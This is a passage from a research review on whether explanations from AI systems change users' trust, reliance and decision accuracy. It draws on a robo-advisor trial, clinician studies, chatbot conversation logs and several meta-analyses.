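*Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a randomised trial on the website of a French robo-advisor, a service that recommends investments automatically. New customers filled in a questionnaire about their finances and received a risk score from 2 to 10. A score of 2 meant putting 70% of their money into funds that protect their capital, and a score of 10 meant putting everything into shares. Customers could accept the recommendation or choose another score before signing.

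In the trial, only the treatment group saw a bar chart showing how factors such as the customer's investment horizon, attitude to risk and need for ready cash contributed to the recommended score. Over 105 days, 3,856 customers signed 4,645 contracts.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed | 2,354 | 2,291 |
| Recommended score accepted | 54.63% | 55.26% |

The difference of 0.6 percentage points could easily be due to chance. If the contracts are treated as independent, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 3.5, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one is possible. The explanation also had no clear effect on how far people moved from the recommended score when they rejected that score.

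Customers accepted most recommendations of 2 to 6, but fewer than half accepted an 8 and fewer than 40% accepted a 9. Scores of 7 to 9 made up about 72% of the contracts. Most people who rejected a recommendation wanted more risk, and nearly three quarters of those who rejected an 8 chose 10 instead. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues suspect that many customers had decided to invest entirely in shares before they saw any advice. If so, these customers did not need an explanation of the score to make up their minds.

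The chart may also have been too impersonal. It showed averages for all customers with the same score. Someone with a score of 9 could compare themselves with that group but could not see which of their own answers had produced the 9. The researchers describe the chart as faithful to the scoring system, and it probably was at the level of groups. But it was far from the personal narratives that Reiter recommends, and the researchers suggest testing narrative or interactive explanations.

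The trial measured acceptance of a score more directly than acceptance of the service, because the researchers analysed only people who signed a contract. For confidentiality reasons, they could not report how many people started signing up. Explanations might have persuaded some hesitant people to sign, or put others off. If the website assigned people to the two groups with equal probability, the similar numbers of contracts suggest that neither effect was large.

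Device and prior use were more clearly associated with acceptance than the chart was. The odds of accepting the score were about 37% higher on a phone than on a computer, and about 39% higher for first-time users than for returning ones. The trial did not assign either factor, so these differences may have other causes. Phone users also opened the page for changing the score less often, possibly because they examined the advice less rather than because they trusted it more.

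Letting people adjust an algorithm's result may increase acceptance more than giving them reasons for it. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people chose between advice from a person and advice from an algorithm, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. When they could not adjust the advice, 66% chose the algorithm, and the share rose by 7 percentage points when they could. Being able to adjust the advice also reduced accuracy, which resembles what happened when Tapestry's allocators overruled the simple algorithm. The robo-advisor let every customer adjust its advice, so its trial could not measure how much this affected acceptance.

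According to Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*, a working paper by Chan finds that people sometimes avoid explanations that would make a decision harder or more uncomfortable. An employee who would rather not know why a system rejected a job applicant might be happier to use it without an explanation.

### Clinicians

Reiter's argument about liability concerns professionals who answer for harm to others, unlike investors, who risk their own money. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues studied a group closer to those professionals in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, asking 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some saw a model's predictions alone, while others also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

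| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

Without a model, clinicians were right 73% of the time. Adding explanations to a good model's predictions raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which is small compared with the margins of error. More importantly, explanations did not significantly reduce the damage done by a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, even though they could highlight parts of the image unrelated to the disease, which should have warned clinicians. These explanations therefore did little to provide what Reiter calls scrutability.

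The study doesn't settle whether liability makes trust necessary for use. The cases were part of an online survey, so a wrong diagnosis harmed nobody and could not lead to a lawsuit. The clinicians also had no option to reject the model permanently. The study does show that medical training did not stop them from following bad advice. Finding out whether liability makes doctors more cautious in hospitals would require comparing how the same clinicians behave in surveys and with real patients.

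### Half a million chatbot replies

Chatbot users have usually chosen to use the system. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The pairs came from 98,007 English-language conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to contribute to research. In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could in principle be checked.

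A language model sorted the users' replies into three groups. Users *checked* an answer if they asked for a source, the reasons behind a claim or confirmation ("Are you sure?"). They *challenged* it if they said it was wrong or proposed a correction. They *accepted* it if they carried on without doing either. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers and accepted the rest.

The researchers also looked at the reasons answers gave for believing them. They used word patterns to find appeals to research, experts, reports or another outside authority, and these matched 31.9% of answers. Only 1.33% of answers included a written web address, a ratio of 24 to 1. In a small sample, only about two thirds of the pattern matches were correct. Adjusting for this gives about 21% of answers and a ratio of about 16 to 1, though the patterns may also have missed some appeals.

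Web addresses may be scarce partly because of how the conversations were saved. In the records from Perplexity, about 40% of the answers with citation-like wording had no surviving link or source. Users may have seen links on the screen that were not saved, so the figures may undercount the links they could click. Even so, the figures suggest that the laboratory experiments on sources, in which many answers came with real links, tested a more favourable situation than many users encounter.

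When an answer included a web address, users were 1.73 times as likely to check it and 1.86 times as likely to challenge it, relative to accepting it. Biswas and Lin controlled for topic, answer length and several other factors, but they did not assign links at random. Chatbots may give links mainly on disputed questions, or links may help users find something to object to. For answers that expressed uncertainty, the ratios were only 1.10 for checking and 1.04 for challenging.

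Saved reasoning traces were more strongly associated with challenging than with checking in the publicly shared conversations, but the reverse was true in the contributed ones. The two collections include different chatbots and different people, and either difference could explain the reversal.

Users' reactions seem to depend more on what they were trying to do than on how the answer was written. The opening request and the position in the conversation predicted reactions with a score of 0.59, compared with 0.55 for features such as links or cautious wording. Both scores are low, since 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned about 70% or more of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) than when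 they wanted help with writing (5%), possibly because it is easier to tell that code still crashes than that a paragraph is weak.

The 71% acceptance rate does not measure trust. Someone who asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg and then asks about toast may believe the first answer, have checked it on another website, or not care whether it is right. The records look the same in all three cases because they don't include clicks on sources or visits to other sites.

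Questioning an answer is just as ambiguous. A user who asks "Are you sure?" has some doubt about the answer but apparently trusts the same chatbot to resolve it. A user who has lost all confidence is likely to leave without replying, and the analysis excludes final answers that got no reply. It therefore tends to miss the people most relevant to Reiter's claim, those who stop using a system because they don't trust it.

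The classification adds some uncertainty. One person reviewed 200 replies labelled as checking and 200 labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels respectively. Nobody measured how many sceptical replies the model had missed, so the true share could be above or below 28.7%. The researchers also did not test whether the answers were correct, so it is impossible to tell from the records whether users sensibly accepted good answers or carelessly accepted everything.

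### Use over months and years

None of these studies followed people long enough to show whether explanations keep them using a system. Tapestry's allocators made repeated decisions with algorithms their employer had given them, so those who accepted less of an algorithm's advice would not necessarily have stopped using it. The chat records cover more than two years, but the analysis measures only reactions within a conversation, so someone who tries a chatbot once can appear as accepting as someone who returns every day.

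The robo-advisor trial came closest to measuring repeated use. The website kept each customer in the same group on return visits, and the researchers counted how often people went through the sign-up process as far as choosing a risk score. Explanations made no difference to that number. But customers may repeat the process because they are keen or because they are undecided. Better measures of acceptance would be whether customers kept their money invested and what they did after the stock market fell.

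The long-term effects of explanations could differ from the short-term ones in either direction. A general explanation might persuade people to try a system, and they might then stay or leave depending on how well it performed. Explanations could then have a lasting effect on adoption even if users soon stopped reading them. Or employees might find an explanation helpful in the first week and then, like the allocators with their simple rule, use it mainly to justify what they already planned to do.

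To test how explanations affect trust and use, a company could give them to a randomly chosen group of staff for six months or a year, while leaving everyone free to stop using the system. It would need to record how often people opened the system, how often they overruled it and whether they were right to do so. It would also need to ask those who stopped why they did, since a drop in use could come from distrust, a slow interface or a change in the job.

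## What the experiments share and where they differ

Explanations raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points in the experiment on fake hotel reviews but not at all in the one on toxic comments. A meta-analysis combines many such results into an average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It can detect effects too small for a single experiment to find and show whether results differ by more than chance would produce.

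### How much explanations add to accuracy

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 papers, all on tasks where each decision was either right or wrong. Some tasks are harder than others, so Haag expressed each result in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s},$$

where $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average accuracies of two groups and $s$ measures how much individuals within a group differ. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the chance that a random person from the first group outscores one from the second is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. For $d = 0.09$, this is $\Phi(0.064)$, or 52.5%.

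| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations | 95% interval | Chance of outscoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 64% |
| Explained advice against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 52.5% |
| The same, low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 51% |
| The same, some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 | 53% |
| The same, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 58% |

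Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's answer, and explanations add little. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is typical of these experiments, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations means nine more correct decisions in a thousand.

Explanations could produce the small pooled gain just by persuading people to accept the AI's advice more often, without helping them judge it. Suppose a task has two options, the AI is right in a share $m$ of cases, and explanations make people accept an additional share $a$ of its answers, right and wrong alike. Accuracy then rises by $a(2m - 1)$. If the AI is right 75% of the time, accepting an additional 1.8% of its answers raises accuracy by 0.9 percentage points.

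Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example by checking whether researchers had assigned people to groups at random and whether they had excluded many participants afterwards. The effect was largest in the studies with the highest risk. Only four studies fell into that category, so they may also have differed in other ways, but without them the average drops to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. (For the studies with some concerns, Haag reports a significant effect alongside an interval that includes zero, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.)

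The small average effect also helps explain why single experiments seem to contradict one another. An experiment with 100 people per group has a margin of error of about 0.28 standard deviations. That is three times a true effect of 0.09, which the experiment would detect only about one time in ten. Researchers would need roughly 1,900 people per group to detect it four times out of five.

Haag's data suggest that much of the disagreement is noise of this kind. Sampling error could not explain about half of the variation between the 68 comparisons. After Haag removed the five most unusual ones, that share fell to 15%, while the average hardly changed. Removing the results that differ most will always make the rest look more alike, and the unusual cases might be the ones where explanations matter. Still, the experiments may disagree less than the individual papers suggest.

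An earlier paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), found similar results. The difference was 0.59 between explained advice and no help, and 0.07 (interval −0.15 to 0.30) between explained advice and advice alone. The analysis covered only nine papers and counted a confidence score as an explanation, whereas Haag counted advice with a confidence score as unexplained.

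Schemmer and colleagues also report that explained advice, compared with no AI, helped far more with text (0.72) than with tables of data (0.01). That comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the explanations and how much from the advice itself. Only one of the text experiments they included, on toxic comments, separated the two, and its three kinds of highlights had effects of −0.09, −0.02 and 0.01.

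Results can differ even within one paper. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) gave people decision rules as explanations in two tasks. By Schemmer's calculation, the rules lowered accuracy by 0.55 standard deviations when people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and raised it by 0.28 when they predicted incomes. With 50 people in each group, the second result could be due to chance, but the first is less likely to be.

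### Explainability and stated trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. Squaring the correlation gives 0.04, so differences in explainability are associated with about 4% of the variation in trust.

The correlation comes from questionnaires in which the same person rates both how explainable a system is and how much they trust it, so it cannot be converted into an effect of showing explanations. If it came from experiments that showed explanations to a random half of the participants, it would correspond to a difference of 0.40 standard deviations, and a person with explanations would report more trust than one without them 61% of the time. That difference would suggest that explanations raise trust about four times as much as they raise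 accuracy.

People who rate a system as more explainable may also report trusting it more, for several reasons. Understanding a system may lead people to trust it. But someone who already trusts a chatbot may rate its explanations generously, and someone who finds it usually right may rate everything about it highly. Some people also choose high numbers on any scale. A survey of 295 doctors in Taiwan found that those who considered AI results more explainable were more inclined to trust them. The survey did not compare doctors who were shown explanations with doctors who were not, so we can't determine from its results which of these reasons applies.

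The meta-analysis itself also has problems. Sampling error does not explain about 78% of the variation between its studies, so the average describes few of them well. Atf and Lewis call the correlation both "moderate" and "weak", and report it as both 0.196 and 0.194. They describe 30 of the 90 studies as qualitative, although they meant to exclude such studies, and it is unclear how interviews could yield a correlation.

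Experiments are better evidence of cause, and some recent ones do find that stated trust rises. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people saw charts about an AI's decisions with and without a text by a language model. Their trust rose by 0.39 standard deviations with the text. This figure divides the average change by the spread of individual *changes*, so it is not comparable with Haag's. If $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's two ratings, the comparable figure is

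$$d = 0.39 \times \sqrt{2(1 - \rho)}.$$

With a correlation of 0.8, for instance, it would be about 0.24.

*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports higher trust after explanations in every format it tested. It used the same 19-item questionnaire as the tweet experiment. In the group given rule-based explanations, the total score rose from 56.4 to 59.9 out of 95. But people answered before and after seeing the explanations, so part of the increase may reflect practice with the system. In the same group, familiarity scores rose from 2.0 to 2.4, and scores for general inclination to trust, which should be a stable trait, rose from 2.7 to 2.9.

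Studies of doctors tend toward the same result but are mostly weak. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten such studies, including the Taiwanese survey, in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*. Five found that explanations raised trust, three found no effect, and two found that trust could rise or fall depending on the explanation. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias, and three had 13 participants or fewer.

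*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts more successes, with higher trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments and better diagnoses in 23 of 34 studies. Counting studies ignores how large and how reliable each effect was. Some of the successes may also be due to the AI's advice rather than its explanations. In one study, accuracy on neurosurgical cases rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations, so the gain cannot be credited to the explanations alone.

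*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combines 287 results on acceptance from 136 studies with over 119,000 people. It examines eight characteristics that developers can change, including transparency. Its summary lists four that significantly influence acceptance: capability, role, scope of expertise and human-likeness. The absence of transparency from this list is only a hint that it matters less, because the list is not presented as complete. The paper's definition of acceptance also covers only attitudes and first use, not whether people keep using a system, which is the subject of Reiter's argument.

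### The cases side by side

Averages hide how explanations change behaviour. The table compares people who saw explanations with people who saw only the system's answer or, for the beer reviews and law-school questions, the answer and the system's confidence in it. For PaperTrail, the comparison is with the simpler interface. "Overall" means the figure combines cases of right and wrong advice, and a dash means there is no usable figure.

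| Task | Explanation | Faithful to the model? | Better alone | Stated trust | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets, 97% classifier (Papenmeier) | Highlighted words | Mostly | – | Down 0.31 of 5 | No clear change | Up, but only 5 cases | – |
| Fake hotel reviews (Lai and Tan) | Highlighted words | Mostly | Model | – | Up overall | Up overall | +10.6 points |
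| Beer reviews (Bansal) | Highlighted words | Roughly | Model, slightly | – | Up | Up | −1 point |
| Law-school questions (Bansal) | Arguments by people | No | Model | – | Up | Up | −1 point |
| Toxic comments (Carton) | Highlighted words | Unclear | People | – | No change overall | No change overall | −0.1 points |
| Job applicants (Hunsicker) | Bar chart | Matched the score | – | No change | Little change | Up | Worse when scores were wrong |
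| Large mazes (Vasconcelos) | Highlighted path | Simulated AI | About equal | – | – | Down | Up |
| Factual questions (Kim) | Written paragraph | No | Model | – | +11.0 points | +4.6 points, unclear | +3.2 points |
| Exam answers (Palod) | Reasoning trace | Partly | Model | – | +14.6 points | −0.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Drafts on Mars research (PaperTrail) | Claims matched to sources | Shows sources only | – | Down 0.54 of 7 | No clear change overall | No clear change overall | – |
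| Respiratory failure (Jabbour) | Highlighted X-ray | Unclear | – | – | – | – | +1.5 points, unclear |

Explanations usually made people follow advice more or left their behaviour unchanged. Only in the maze tasks did they clearly make people follow wrong advice less often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) fits this pattern. Adding written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but changed how often people followed advice by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

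Whether an explanation was faithful to the model does not predict which experiments succeeded. Word highlights that reflected the model fairly well accompanied a large gain for hotel reviews but none for beer reviews. Kim's paragraphs could not have been faithful, because ChatGPT wrote them for answers chosen in advance, yet average accuracy rose slightly. Only the experiments with random highlights, for tweets and hotel reviews, varied faithfulness while keeping everything else equal, so the experiments as a whole are a poor test of how much faithfulness matters.

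### The gap in skill

If a model is much better than the people using it, anything that makes them follow it more will improve their results. By the earlier formula, if people blindly accept an additional 20% of the model's answers, their accuracy should change by 20% of the gap between the model's accuracy and their own.

Comparing this prediction with the text experiments requires the scores of people who worked without help. Schemmer and colleagues list these scores for Bansal's tasks, and the scores differ from what the pilot tests suggested. On the law-school questions, people alone scored 58%, compared with 67% in the pilot, so the model had a seven-point advantage, though the researchers had hoped for none.

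| Task | Model's accuracy minus people's | Predicted change | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | +35.9 | +7.2 | +10.6 |
| Law-school questions | +7.0 | +1.4 | −1.0 |
| Beer reviews | +2.0 | +0.4 | −1.0 |
| Book reviews | −3.5 | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Toxic comments | −16.9 | −3.4 | −0.1 |

The gap explains why hotel reviews stand out. It does not predict the direction of the smaller changes, but these are all within their margins of error. For toxic comments, highlights did not make people agree with the model more, so its poor accuracy did no further harm. The explanation is therefore plausible but depends heavily on one task.

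The evidence that the gap matters is stronger for AI advice in general. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

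Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was equally accurate on each. For fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People could have reached 69% by accepting a random 78% of the AI's answers. For pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Accepting answers at random cannot beat the better of the two individual scores, so these people must have known something about when to accept the AI's answer.

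Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference in this meta-analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers may wish to give the question less attention. Their test was indirect, because it compared experiments with explanations to other experiments without them. Haag compared results with and without explanations within the same experiments, which is better suited to finding a small effect.

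About 85% of Vaccaro's results came from tasks with a fixed set of options, where people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). On tasks such as writing, the average effect was positive (0.19), though this could be due to chance. Much everyday use of chatbots is closer to writing than to choosing a label, so the pooled evidence is most limited for a very common use. PaperTrail is the only case in the comparison that involved editing a text.

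### Checking and expertise

Fok and Weld propose that explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. The maze result fits this idea, since anyone could see a path cross a wall. The exam answers may also fit, since a written solution can contain a visible mistake. But traces did not make people accept fewer wrong answers, so if checking helped, it was mostly by reassuring people about right ones.

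Haag tested a cruder version of this idea by comparing types of explanation. Word or feature highlights had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Haag prefers the theory of cognitive fit, which holds that people do better when the form of the information suits the task. On this view, the same highlights could help with one task and distract from another. But the meta-analysis has no data that measure fit. Like ease of checking, fit can explain almost any result if researchers judge it after seeing the result.

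Expertise could make explanations more or less useful, because an expert can check an explanation better but has less to learn from it. The quiz enthusiasts used highlights well, while Tapestry's experienced allocators used their understanding of the simple rule to overrule good advice.

Medical studies are similarly mixed. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an X-ray experiment in which 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine diagnosed more accurately with explanations (p = 0.042), while 106 radiologists showed no clear benefit (p = 0.12). Non-specialists may have more to gain, but one result just below the usual threshold of 0.05 and one above it do not show that the groups differ.

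In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, specialists did benefit from explanations. The average balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists, which gives equal weight to finding cancers and ruling them out, was 79.9% with an AI's advice and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Every dermatologist worked under both conditions, a design Haag excludes because practice in one condition can carry over to the next.

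Across Vaccaro's experiments, the type of participant made no significant difference. Expertise could still matter, since opposite effects could cancel out.

### Stakes and responsibility

Very few experiments varied what participants had to lose. The maze experiments varied the reward for a right answer, but that does not show whether explanations work better when more is at stake. The studies with doctors used recorded cases, and the robo-advisor's customers risked their own money but weren't liable to anyone else. The stakes therefore can't explain the differences between these results, and Reiter's claim about liable professionals remains largely untested.

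*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 200 people classified prices with an AI's help. Some of them saw which features had influenced the AI's recommendation. The experiment measured how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one and how responsible they felt.

Explanations had opposing effects on such mistakes. They made the AI seem more transparent, which by itself was associated with fewer mistakes. But transparency was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a greater tendency to hold the AI responsible for the decision, and both were associated with more mistakes. In a hypothetical case, transparency might directly prevent four mistakes per hundred decisions, while added trust causes three and shifted responsibility causes two. The net increase would be only one, so an experiment that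 reported only the total would find almost no effect.

This could help explain why so many average effects are close to zero. But the researchers assigned only the explanations at random. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility with questions, so other differences between participants could explain the links between them. Participants also faced little personal risk. A doctor who remains legally liable may find it harder to shift responsibility to the AI, in which case explanations could be safer in a hospital than in an online experiment.

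### Ratings and behaviour

Findings about trust differ partly because researchers measured it differently. Three of the compared experiments recorded both stated trust and behaviour. In those three, explanations never raised stated trust, even for job applicants, where they increased over-reliance.

In the experiments where stated trust rose, people rated the system both with and without explanations, which may encourage them to notice the difference and rate the version with explanations higher. This cannot fully explain the rise, because PaperTrail's participants also used both versions and trusted the more detailed one less. PaperTrail was slow and flagged possible faults, whereas fluent text from a language model gives people little reason to complain.

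Trust ratings and behaviour are loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their trust in the AI and their intention to rely on it correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings account for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Ratings were higher among people who used the AI's explanations more often and lower among those who used the underlying evidence more often. Reading the evidence may have made people more sceptical, or sceptical people may have been more likely to read it.
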